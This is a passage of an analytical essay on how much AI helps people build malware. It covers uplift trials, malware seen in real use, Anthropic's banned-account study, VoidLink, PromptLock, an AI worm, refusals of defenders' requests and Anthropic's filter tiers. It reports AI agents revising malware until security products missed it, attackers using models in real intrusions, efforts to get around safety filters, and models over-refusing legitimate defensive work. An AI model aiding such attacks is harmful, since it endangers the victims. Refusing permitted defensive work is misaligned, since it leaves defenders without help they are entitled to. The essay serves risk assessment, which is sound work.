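The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. With AI, 65% of people reached the internal network, compared with 15% without it. That is a gap of 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 76, ignoring the pairing. A trial with 20 people in each group can therefore be large enough when the effect is very big. The corresponding $U$ is 4.3, below Vaccaro and colleagues' example of 5, but I think any reasonable assessor would call this gain significant.

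Whether people appear to add anything to the agent's performance depends on how the researchers measure success. The agent scored higher alone than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network, while most people working with it did. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so its failure to get in may have been bad luck. Still, a trial that recorded only scores would have missed this advantage of working together.

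These results also weaken the idea that AI mainly helps novices. Most participants in this trial gained a lot, even though the task was meant for people with penetration testing experience. However, someone without AI got the best individual score.

### No public trial on building malware

No public trial measures how much AI helps people build malware. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public work on harmful tasks lists nine evaluations, of which eight concern biological, chemical or related weapons and the ninth is Meta's hacking trial. RAND's tasks and the penetration tests involved getting into systems. The closest work on malware is a study in *REx86* (2025) that randomly assigned cybersecurity students to analyse a malware sample with or without comments from an AI model. The students were reading malware, as defenders do, rather than writing it.

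Two lessons from the trials on hacking still apply to malware development. A trial of a chatbot provides little evidence of how much an agent would help. And novices may gain most at the beginning of a task, so a trial should record whether participants produced a first working version as well as whether the final program was reliable.

The size of the effect in RAND's trial doesn't carry over to malware development. Participants in the trial had to find their way through unfamiliar systems to a checkable answer. Building malware is more like ordinary software development, which current models do very well, so uplift might be larger. It might also be smaller, because a novice may be unable to tell whether a program that works on their own computer would also work on thousands of others. Risk estimates therefore should not treat RAND's figure of 18 points as a measure of uplift in malware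 development.

### Should these trials be standard?

Vaccaro and colleagues think developers should measure how much their models help people cause harm. Companies promise to watch for models that "significantly help" dangerous users, but benchmarks don't measure help, and testers who try to provoke harmful answers usually stop once they get one, without finding out whether a user could have acted on the answer or found it elsewhere. For each important danger, Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish results for people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. They also want national AI safety institutes to review the plans for each trial in private before it begins, so that researchers can't choose a convenient measure of success afterwards. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators require developers to report uplift.

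Cost is a weaker objection to these trials than it seems. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan, or 40,000 yuan in total, though staff and test networks would have added to that. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says the main barrier is a shortage of talented people, especially people who can run operations well. It recommends building dedicated teams, but says trials for many other critical threats will probably be substantially harder to design and run.

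Ethics is a bigger problem for malware, because a realistic trial would teach hundreds of people to build it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose safe substitute tasks, backed by evidence that uplift on the substitute predicts uplift on the dangerous task. They suggest accepting a correlation as low as 0.25, which is too loose because uplift on the substitute would then explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task. Checking the correlation would also require measuring uplift on some dangerous tasks, which the substitute is supposed to avoid.

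The harmless program suggested earlier for automated reliability tests would also be a good substitute for malware in a trial with people. A model has no reason to refuse to help with it, so the company would have to test its safeguards separately.

Choosing the right difficulty is also hard. RAND's harder tasks went from too hard for almost everyone to easy for an agent within months, so a trial should include tasks at several levels. RAND now also wants tests with active defenders. These would be more realistic but much more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

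That leaves timing, which I think is the most serious objection. A good trial takes months, and companies release models faster than that. One answer, from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), is to run trials only after significant advances in capability. GovAI's post proposes a separate series of trials about every six months, independent of any company's release schedule. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

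$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Here each $B$ is a model's score on a benchmark and each $\beta$ is how strongly that score predicts uplift. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a set limit. This is a good long-term aim, but fitting the formula requires more trials than it has benchmarks, and no trials exist for malware. The formula could also fail when people most need it, because a change like the move from chatbots to agents can alter what users achieve by far more than benchmark scores would predict.

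A company could run a trial of a model that looks close to a threshold while only vetted users have access to it. If the company has to decide sooner, it should treat the result of an older trial as a minimum estimate of uplift, since later models and better tools are likely to help people more.

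## Checking the tests against malware found in use

Benchmarks and trials measure what people could do with a model, but not whether attackers want that help or would get just as far without it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) criticized researchers for treating success on cyber tasks as direct evidence of risk. Risk also depends on how often attackers adopt a capability and how much harm they do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little skill and doesn't make them easier to catch.

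Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot in the middle of a job, worded so as not to sound malicious. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% to 99% of them and got 33% to 55% right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers sped up known techniques but did not save much money or enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. This rating was their own judgement, since they had no data on how many attackers used chatbots this way. The models they tested are also now very old.

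Lukošiūtė and Swanda had better evidence from phishing. By the end of 2022 anyone could use ChatGPT to write a fluent phishing email, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If that is right, attackers had been limited by the supply of web addresses rather than by the quality of their writing. Similarly, AI help with malware might not lead to more attacks if the hard part is getting into the network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may just take time to adopt new tools.

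### Unit 42's 405 samples

In August 2026 Unit 42 published the most direct attempt to measure how much AI-linked malware reaches real victims. It searched for 405 samples in records from computers running Palo Alto Networks' security software, excluding test systems. Only 12 (3%) appeared there, and the software raised alerts on all 12. Most of the rest were demonstration code, samples that organisations use to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding.

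The samples' connection to AI was often loose. Unit 42 included a program if AI was a working part of it, helped to deliver it or featured in its branding, so a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name qualified. Even among the 12 samples found on customers' machines, the links vary a lot:

| Malware | Samples | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, a ransomware family | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
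| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app containing a backdoor | 1 | It posed as an AI application |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reporting placed it in an attack that used AI |
| Oyster, a backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 offers only a general remark that attackers use AI to write such code |
| A malicious file posing as part of a security product | 1 | Attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded lures |

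(Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its sample list has eight, the number needed to reach the total of 12.) FunkSec is the only family in the table for which Unit 42 cites an assessment that AI wrote some of the malware itself, so the 3% does not estimate how often AI-built malware reaches its targets.

A bigger problem is that the records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before the report came out. Malware written after June 2025 could not have appeared in them, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 samples are newer than that. If half were, the 12 would make up about 6% of the samples that could have appeared.

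The share of samples also differs from the share of attacks. Recipe Lister counts as one sample, but it reached more than 50 organisations. If researchers had uploaded another thousand harmless prototypes, the 3% would have fallen below 1%, even though the number of attacks would have been the same. Unit 42 also identified each sample by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, so a new build of the same program would not have matched. AI makes new builds easier to produce, so this kind of search probably misses more as attackers use AI more.

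Arctic Wolf, another security company, examined a different collection of AI-assisted malware and found that antivirus software that looks for known code had missed 39% of the samples when they were collected. This is compatible with Unit 42's perfect record, because Palo Alto Networks' products also watch what a program does when it runs. Unit 42's result is therefore little reassurance for an organisation with only basic antivirus software. Arctic Wolf could link 1.4% of its samples to known targeted attacks or known attackers. Like the 3%, this figure is low partly because investigators can only match samples to attacks they know about.

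### What banned users asked Claude to do

Security companies mostly see malware after someone has released it or uploaded it to a scanner, but an AI company can see people building it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to the methods in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and found malware development in 560 accounts (67%).

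So demand for this kind of help is high, although 67% probably overstates the share among all malicious users. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and someone building malware is likely to leave more detail than someone who asks a few questions about a target. The category is also broad, with examples ranging from technically demanding code to custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically. Nobody has published how many of the 560 built anything complex, or anything that worked.

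The study also gave each account a risk score, which is the sum of three parts:

$$S = T + V + I$$

$T$, worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. $V$, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model and the way the user reached it could enable the harm. $I$, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them to catch cases such as a person who has built working malware but has no known victim. With 25 points each for $T$ and $V$ and none for $I$, that person would score 50, above the study's average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

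Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the accounts were split roughly evenly between the two halves, the rise is far too large to be chance. But Anthropic's detection also improved, and Guru and colleagues concede that this may have uncovered more serious cases. The scoring may also have contributed. A more capable model can enable more harm, so $V$ could rise after a new release even if users achieved nothing more than before.

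An assessor can learn more from the change in what people were doing than from the change in their scores. Building tools and malware became 12% less common in the second half, while looking for accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common. Only 54 users had Claude help them move between machines, but their average risk score was 56.4, and this activity was the best marker of a high-risk user. This is partly circular, because someone already inside a victim's network tends to get more points for impact. Asking for malware was so common that it did little to distinguish the most dangerous users from the rest.

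One attacker, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got the maximum score of 100. It used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users did, but it stood out because it had Claude Code run large parts of the attack with existing open-source tools. An assessor who looked only for help with complex malware could have missed the most serious case in the study.

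Like the 12,000 attempts behind Google DeepMind's framework, these accounts don't show where AI helps attackers most. For that, individual cases are more useful.

### Ransomware from a developer who seemed unable to write it

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who used Claude to develop ransomware and had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Packages cost $400 to $1,200. The ransomware encrypted files, made them harder to recover and had features for avoiding security software. Anthropic concluded that the seller appeared unable to build the complex parts, or fix them when they failed, without AI.

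This is close to the concern behind many frameworks, that a person with little skill could produce something that used to need a skilled developer. But it is a single case with no comparison group. The seller might have managed something similar by adapting public code or paying a programmer. Anthropic also had to judge the seller's skill from the outside, and a competent developer in a hurry may ask a model basic questions too.

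The quality of the ransomware is also unclear. Anthropic calls it capable and lists its features, but gives no test results from a range of machines and no number of sales or victims. A program with many features can still crash often, so this missing evidence is the report's most important gap for an assessor who treats reliability as the main sign of complexity.

The prices are close to the roughly $1,000 that Halstead and Righetti found for destructive payloads, so buyers could probably have got something similar elsewhere and gained little uplift. The seller may still have gained a great deal from Claude. Ransomware as a whole would become more dangerous only if many such sellers drove prices down or quality up, and their customers could also get into victims' networks.

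FunkSec is evidence that malware from inexperienced developers reaches real machines. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, associates it with novices using AI, and it accounts for eight of Unit 42's 12 samples. Unit 42 noticed that the developer had produced seven builds in six days and took this as a sign that AI had sped up the work. That pace is weak evidence of AI help, since programmers without AI often compile their work several times a day.

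The same Anthropic report describes, by contrast, a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples of this malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating it. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which may mean the malware was already in use, though researchers and malware developers also upload files. This developer presumably could have done much of the work alone, so the main gain was probably speed.

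### VoidLink and the skilled developer

The best-documented case of fast development is VoidLink, a framework for secretly controlling Linux computers, especially cloud servers. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), an AI coding tool wrote almost all of it, probably under the direction of one capable person. The paper bases this on source code and planning documents that the developer accidentally left on an open server. VoidLink was so well engineered that researchers first thought a coordinated team had built it. The developer had the AI plan the project, then write and test the code in stages. Work began in late November 2025, and by 4 December VoidLink was functional and had more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point's researchers gave a model the same specifications, it produced code that resembled the original.

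The costing model that Calleja and colleagues applied to older malware shows how unusual this is. With the settings that gave about 180 person-months for Zeus, 88,000 lines come out at

$$E = 2.4 \times 88^{1.05} \approx 264 \text{ person-months}$$

or about 21 months for a team of 13. Nobody should conclude that AI made the developer hundreds of times faster, because AI tools can produce far more lines than a job needs. The better conclusion is that the length of a program no longer indicates how much human work went into it.

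Check Point's own comparison is also shaky. It contrasts the single week with a plan for 30 weeks of work by three teams, but the AI wrote that plan, and nobody tested whether human teams would have needed that long. The developer also gave the AI a small existing codebase, which Check Point thinks the AI rewrote completely. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, found VoidLink victims dating back to September 2025, two months before the planning documents. According to Talos, those victims had version 1.0 and the documents describe version 2.0. If so, the week was spent on a second version, and the developer may have learned a lot from the first. Talos still thinks that a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in two months without AI, so AI seems to have sped up the work, though by an unknown amount.

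VoidLink is strong evidence that AI can help a skilled developer produce complex malware quickly. It is much weaker evidence that AI can help novices do the same, because the developer knew what to ask for and could tell whether the result was good. The case therefore fits the European definition of cyber offence better than Microsoft's High level, which is about less skilled attackers.

There is less evidence about what VoidLink did to its victims. Talos linked it to a group that may have been active since 2019 and whose victims were mostly technology companies, with some in finance. The group got in with stolen passwords and software flaws, and Talos saw no sign that it used AI during the intrusions. AI seems to have made the malware much easier to write without changing the other stages of the attack. Talos also couldn't rule out that the intrusions were authorised security exercises,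 so no criminal damage has been confirmed from VoidLink, the clearest example of complex AI-written malware.

Lists of AI malware often put VoidLink next to PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG, which call an AI model while they run. PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code, and LAMEHUG uses a model to generate commands that collect information about the victim's computer. *AI Malware*, a report by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, places PROMPTFLUX at level 1 (experimenting) on a five-level maturity scale. It places LAMEHUG at level 3 (optimizing) because the Russian state group APT28 appears to have used it. These programs matter to defenders, who can look for unexpected connections to AI services, but they are evidence of how attackers build AI into their tools, not of how much a model helps people write complex malware.

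### What the record leaves out

Nobody would know that AI wrote VoidLink if its developer had been more careful. Check Point Research's later *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) advises analysts to assume AI involvement by default. That may be sensible when investigating an attack, but it is no use for measuring uplift, because a count of AI-assisted programs would then include every new program.

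When analysts miss AI's part in writing malware, the public record also misrepresents who benefits from AI. Suppose people build 100 malicious programs with AI, 80 of them crude and 20 sophisticated. Analysts recognise AI's part in 40 of the crude ones, whose developers are careless, but in only one of the sophisticated ones. Only 2% of the 41 known cases are then sophisticated, compared with 20% of all the programs. These numbers are invented, but the real record probably errs in the same direction. Check Point's researchers similarly note that the most capable users of AI leave far fewer traces on criminal forums.

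Successful malware may never be discovered or reported, particularly spyware, which works best when nobody finds it. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives dangerous help with malware and that, if it does, there is a 10% chance that investigators would find and publish a clear case within a few months. If no case appears in that time, the assessor's estimate should fall only to about 28%.

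Real cases also lag behind the models that companies have to assess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits its safeguards for this. If that's correct, the safeguards worked, but the lack of cases doesn't show what attackers could do with Fable or Mythos if the safeguards failed.

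An AI developer sees only its own users, but attackers may use a rival's model or run an open one on their own computers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that this activity would become harder for developers to see as open models improved. The 12% fall in tool and malware development among Anthropic's banned users could mean that attackers had lost interest, or that some had taken this work elsewhere. Developers also tend not to know what happens to malware after it leaves their platform, which may be why Anthropic had no victim count for the ransomware seller. Security companies can find the victims but often can't tell how the attacker wrote the program. AI developers and security companies could learn much more by matching their records, as Anthropic did when it traced code from Claude to VirusTotal.

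Commercial interest is a further source of bias, because security companies sell protection and alarming claims bring attention. Recorded Future counted four reports of a "first-ever" kind of AI malware or attack between July and November 2025, and other researchers dismissed many of the claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming. One of the four, PromptLock, turned out to be a prototype for an academic paper. In Expel's *AI malware*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that "not a single claim" in another paper was factual. That paper connected WannaCry with generative AI, although WannaCry spread in 2017. It was eventually withdrawn, but executives had already used it to justify spending on security.

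Security companies can benefit commercially from reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. Unit 42's finding that existing products stop AI malware is convenient for a company that sells such products, just as a "first documented case" is convenient for Check Point. This does not make either claim wrong, but an assessor can put more trust in details that make a company's story less exciting, such as Talos's admission that VoidLink's victims may have been taking part in an exercise.

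### Faster attacks or an early warning

Unit 42 interprets the evidence as showing that AI has made attackers faster but not more successful. It argues that AI has changed how people write malware, but that the finished program still behaves like malware, and developers have not yet used AI to solve the separate problem of getting it past defences. Recorded Future largely agrees and calls AI a "force multiplier" for techniques that attackers already had.

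The strongest challenge to Unit 42's view comes from an espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic connects the group with the Russian state and identified more than 20 organisations it targeted, many of them in Ukrainian and European governments. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, revised the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The agents were therefore working directly on the problem that Unit 42 thought attackers had not solved.

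The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's main point is that attackers can now, "at least in theory", outpace *static* detection, which recognises known code. Unit 42's argument rests largely on detecting what a program does, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the revised malware evaded that kind of detection. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers can do but not what most are doing. However, Anthropic's cases are more than a year newer than most of Unit 42's data, which matters because the field changes quickly.

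Anthropic agrees with the sceptics that the attacks were familiar, relying on things like stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, but they had become cheaper to carry out. Familiar attacks can still do more harm if groups can attempt more of them. A group that attempts ten attacks a year and succeeds in 5% of them will succeed about once every two years. If AI lets it attempt 40 at the same success rate, it will succeed about twice a year. The number of victims would quadruple, but an analyst who measured only the success rate would see no change. "Acceleration without greater success" is therefore reassuring only if it refers to the total number of successful attacks, and Unit 42's data can't show whether that total has risen.

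Those who see an early warning argue that malware made with AI help is becoming more sophisticated. FunkSec, from January 2025, was the work of apparent novices, and by that December one capable developer had built VoidLink. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the developers had such different skills. But Recorded Future, despite its scepticism, also calls the AI-run espionage campaign of November 2025 an early warning and expects attackers to need less human involvement over time.

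Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a version of this argument as an objection to their own paper. The objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testers should measure many of them and watch for the ones that models master first. They accept that their list of risk factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to measure. That choice has become easier for malware because the ability is no longer a theoretical concern. Criminals are selling AI-built ransomware and a skilled developer has produced VoidLink, although the effect on the number of victims is unknown.

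Future data could show which of the two readings is right. If AI mainly speeds up work that attackers could already do, the number of malware samples should grow while the number of serious incidents stays about the same. If the early cases are a warning, AI-built malware should start to appear in investigations of successful attacks, including attacks by people with no previous record. Unit 42 could begin by repeating its search with records from after June 2025, counting only programs that AI helped to write and reporting how many organisations each one reached.

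## Separating defensive research from offensive use

To test whether AI could have written VoidLink, Check Point's researchers gave a model the developer's specifications and had it recreate the program. They were investigating an attack, but anyone who saw only their request would have seen someone asking for malware.

Defenders regularly need help with malware. Malware analysts take apart captured programs to learn what they do and how to remove them. Red teams imitate known criminal groups, with an organisation's permission, to find out whether it would notice an attack. People who build detection tools need examples of malicious behaviour to test them on, including variants that no attacker has used yet. A model that can do all this well could also help someone write malware, so a developer who wants to help only defenders has to tell them apart from attackers by looking at the user and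 the situation.

### Clues outside the wording

Persistence is malware's ability to stay on a computer after a restart. An analyst cleaning up an infection might ask a model how a certain persistence mechanism works. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example because an attacker could ask it in the same words.

Information about the user, the target and the stage of the attack can also help. A hospital's security team is more likely to be doing defensive work than an anonymous user who opened an account yesterday. Work on a test network is less worrying than work on a named company's server, unless the company has given permission. Explaining malware that has already struck is further from causing harm than getting a program onto new machines. In Guru and colleagues' study of banned Claude accounts, moving between machines was a better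 marker of a high-risk user than asking for malware. But penetration testers also move between machines, so the stage alone can't show whether the work is offensive.

The weight of a clue depends on how much more often attackers show it than defenders do:

$$\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(D \mid c)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(c \mid A)}{P(c \mid D)}$$

Here $A$ means that the user is an attacker, $D$ that the user is a defender, and $c$ is the clue. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a certain kind of help is an attacker, so the odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 9. The clue might be the statement "I am authorised to do this", which anyone can type. If attackers and defenders type it equally often, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

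If half of the defenders but only 1% of the attackers can pass a check of their identity and employer, the odds that someone who passes is an attacker fall to 1 to 450. For someone who doesn't pass, the odds rise to about 1 to 4.5, even though half of all defenders are in that group. These numbers are invented, but any such check makes it much safer to help the people who pass, and also makes students, independent researchers and small firms without the right papers look more suspicious than before.

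### What refusals cost defenders

Campbell and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse to help defenders. They examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B responded to 2,390 legitimate prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) and zero for reading logs.

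Those figures count vague, generic answers as well as flat refusals. The models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. The models refused most often on the tasks closest to an attacker's work, and that pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. These percentages match what one would get by dividing all 2,390 prompts by whether they contained such a word, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the students were asking for. A further test suggests that single words explain little. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827 at predicting refusals, while one that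 used only the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572.

Requests in which students said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than the rest (11.6%). When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of attack words because the tasks stayed the same. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation is much weaker evidence because, judging from the published percentages, it seems to be based on about ten prompts.

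A model has some reason to distrust these claims, since attackers make them too. But such a claim is a warning sign only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and the competition data can't show that because they include no attackers.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can choose tools that never refuse. Attackers who use commercial models also meet refusals, as half of the AI users in RAND's trial did, but they can switch to an open model more easily than a company whose rules limit which software its staff may use. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent that meets a refusal halfway through cleaning up an infection may leave the job unfinished, whereas a person can rephrase the question.

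### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Another approach is to classify requests by the output the user wants rather than the user's purpose. A user can run a working program as received but would have to turn an explanation into a program first. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, used this distinction to build a set of 1,554 prompts that ask for what they call executable weapons.

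Young and Moody started with four public collections containing 17,175 prompts. Removing duplicates, reworked versions of the same request and questions that plainly didn't ask for code left 3,133. Five AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, labelled every prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and a label needed three of the five votes. This produced 1,618 code prompts and 1,515 knowledge prompts. A final check on length and quality reduced the code prompts to 1,554, and they kept 388 knowledge prompts for comparison.

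The five models used as judges agreed very well. Fleiss' $\kappa$, which measures agreement among more than two judges and corrects for chance, was 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five returned a usable label. The vote was unanimous on 87% of those prompts. Across all 3,133 prompts, it was unanimous on 69.3%, but about two-thirds of the rest were missing at least one label.

The five judges disagreed mainly on CySecBench, where many prompts use verbs such as "design" or "examine" that could call for either a program or a plan. Agreement on it, measured by $\kappa$, was 0.775, compared with 0.942 for a general set of harmful requests. On MalwareBench, all five judges labeled every prompt a request for code. On RMCBench, $\kappa$ was about zero even though the judges hardly disagreed. When nearly every prompt gets the same label, almost complete agreement is expected by chance, so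 $\kappa$ is uninformative.

The first paper reported that no prompt was too ambiguous to label. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), a larger follow-up, counts 98 of the same prompts as ambiguous. The first paper's breakdown supports the correction, because it includes prompts whose winning label had only two votes.

The follow-up covers 6,675 prompts from eight collections, including 4,748 code prompts. A new panel of judges reached a lower $\kappa$ of 0.767, but its labels matched the first panel's on 94.45% of the prompts they shared. Young and Moody take this as evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on the choice of judges. However, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, although Young and Moody say that the panels had no judge in common. Both panels also used the same instructions and the same eight examples, and neither paper compares the labels with those of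 human experts. The agreement is still high enough to show that AI models can apply the distinction consistently.

The follow-up also ran into the problem it was trying to measure when one provider's content filter blocked a judge from labeling 123 of the prompts, even though the judge only had to answer with a single word.

Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge clearly improves a test of refusals, since coding models refuse requests for code much less often than requests for harmful knowledge. But a developer can't use the distinction to decide whom to help. A red team's request for imitation ransomware and a criminal's request for real ransomware are both requests for code, while a request for a plan to attack a hospital counts as knowledge. The judges put 971 of the 1,377 innocent-sounding prompts in Innoc2Scam-bench into the category that their instructions equate with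 weapons. That label describes the form of the answer, and the malicious purpose is inferred from the collection in which the prompt appeared.

### PromptLock and the AI worm

Researchers sometimes build malware themselves to learn what AI makes possible. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it had found on VirusTotal and named PromptLock. ESET had seen no attacks using it and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September the company added that a group of academics had contacted it about a research prototype that closely resembled the samples.

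The academics were at New York University's engineering school. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, they had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET found it without knowing where it came from. Md Raz, the project's lead author, said the team wanted to find out whether a threat not yet seen in use was feasible.

The NYU researchers' main argument for building PromptLock is that it gives defenders time to prepare, because they can study how a working prototype behaves, which a written warning wouldn't allow. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that real attackers are probably developing similar tools already. In November 2025, Google reported finding malware that called a language model while running. This fits that view, but the report can't show whether the malware's developers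 started before the publicity about PromptLock.

The case against begins with the team's decision to withhold many of its scripts and records because attackers might use them. In doing so, the team conceded that full publication could have done harm. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) state that they worked in an isolated environment, never deployed what they generated outside it and released no usable ransomware. The upload to VirusTotal fits poorly with that statement, because it gave an outside company the program and the team had no control over what happened next. NYU says that the program won't work outside the laboratory. If that's right, the leak probably did little damage, but a team with a more complete program could have made the same mistake.

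Coverage of PromptLock also misled people about what criminals were doing. Raz called the discovery "a stroke of luck" and acknowledged that the coverage spread widely because reports presented the program, a research prototype, as one found in the wild. Such errors make the public record less reliable for anyone using it to judge how attackers use AI. Researchers could avoid them by telling security companies before they upload a prototype, or by marking the file as theirs.

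The worm that the CleverHans group described in June 2026 is riskier than malware that someone has to install, because a program that spreads by itself is harder to recall. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment. They used a model that anyone can download and didn't say which one. They thought the work showed that self-sustaining AI-driven threats "are no longer theoretical" and that the world wasn't ready for them.

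That last claim can support either side. If defenders aren't ready, they need the warning, but a publication also reaches attackers before the defences exist. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had no direct part in the study, called it a wake-up call. He also described the technology as dual use, since AI that finds hidden weaknesses can help fix them. He is right about the ability, but with worms, attackers may benefit before defenders do, as Halstead and Righetti expect.

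Keeping the model's name secret makes the worm harder to copy, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment. Assessors can't tell which models have this capability or whether a newer one does better. A reasonable compromise would be to give the details to AI developers, government testers and security companies, and publish only the result.

Building a prototype is easiest to justify when existing evidence can't answer the research question and a harmless substitute couldn't either. PromptLock met the first condition in 2025, when there was little evidence about ransomware that writes its own code. Another prototype of the same kind would be much harder to defend now that attackers have used such programs. Researchers also can't assume that isolation will hold, as the Hugging Face incident showed a month after the worm study appeared.

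### Anthropic's blocks and exceptions

AI companies have to make these decisions for millions of users at once. Anthropic trains the filters for its Fable 5 model to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware; ransomware; stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
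| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Reverse engineering malware, reading logs, responding to incidents | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic puts work in the top category when it helps attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly do some of this work. For high-risk work, it says context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A filter that reads only the conversation can't check either, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for ordinary users.

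Taking malware apart is benign and changing it is prohibited, but defenders may also have reasons to change it. An analyst may need to alter a sample so that it runs safely in a laboratory, and someone testing a detection tool may want a new variant. Anthropic also sets its filters with a "safety margin", so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

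When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its filters for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model were together active in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is an average over all users, so if one session in 50 involved security work and the filters interrupted every one of them, only 2% of all sessions would be affected. Complaints from specialists are better evidence of how filters disrupt security work, though they can't show how common the problem is. In April 2026, before Fable 5 launched, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude was stopping researchers in the middle of exploit work, and that something earlier in a conversation could make it reject a simple follow-up.

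The filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tests, but none of those tests involved attempts to evade the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the filters and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. An attacker whose request is blocked still gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8, and can also use another company's model.

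Defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, building detection | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitating attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
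| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

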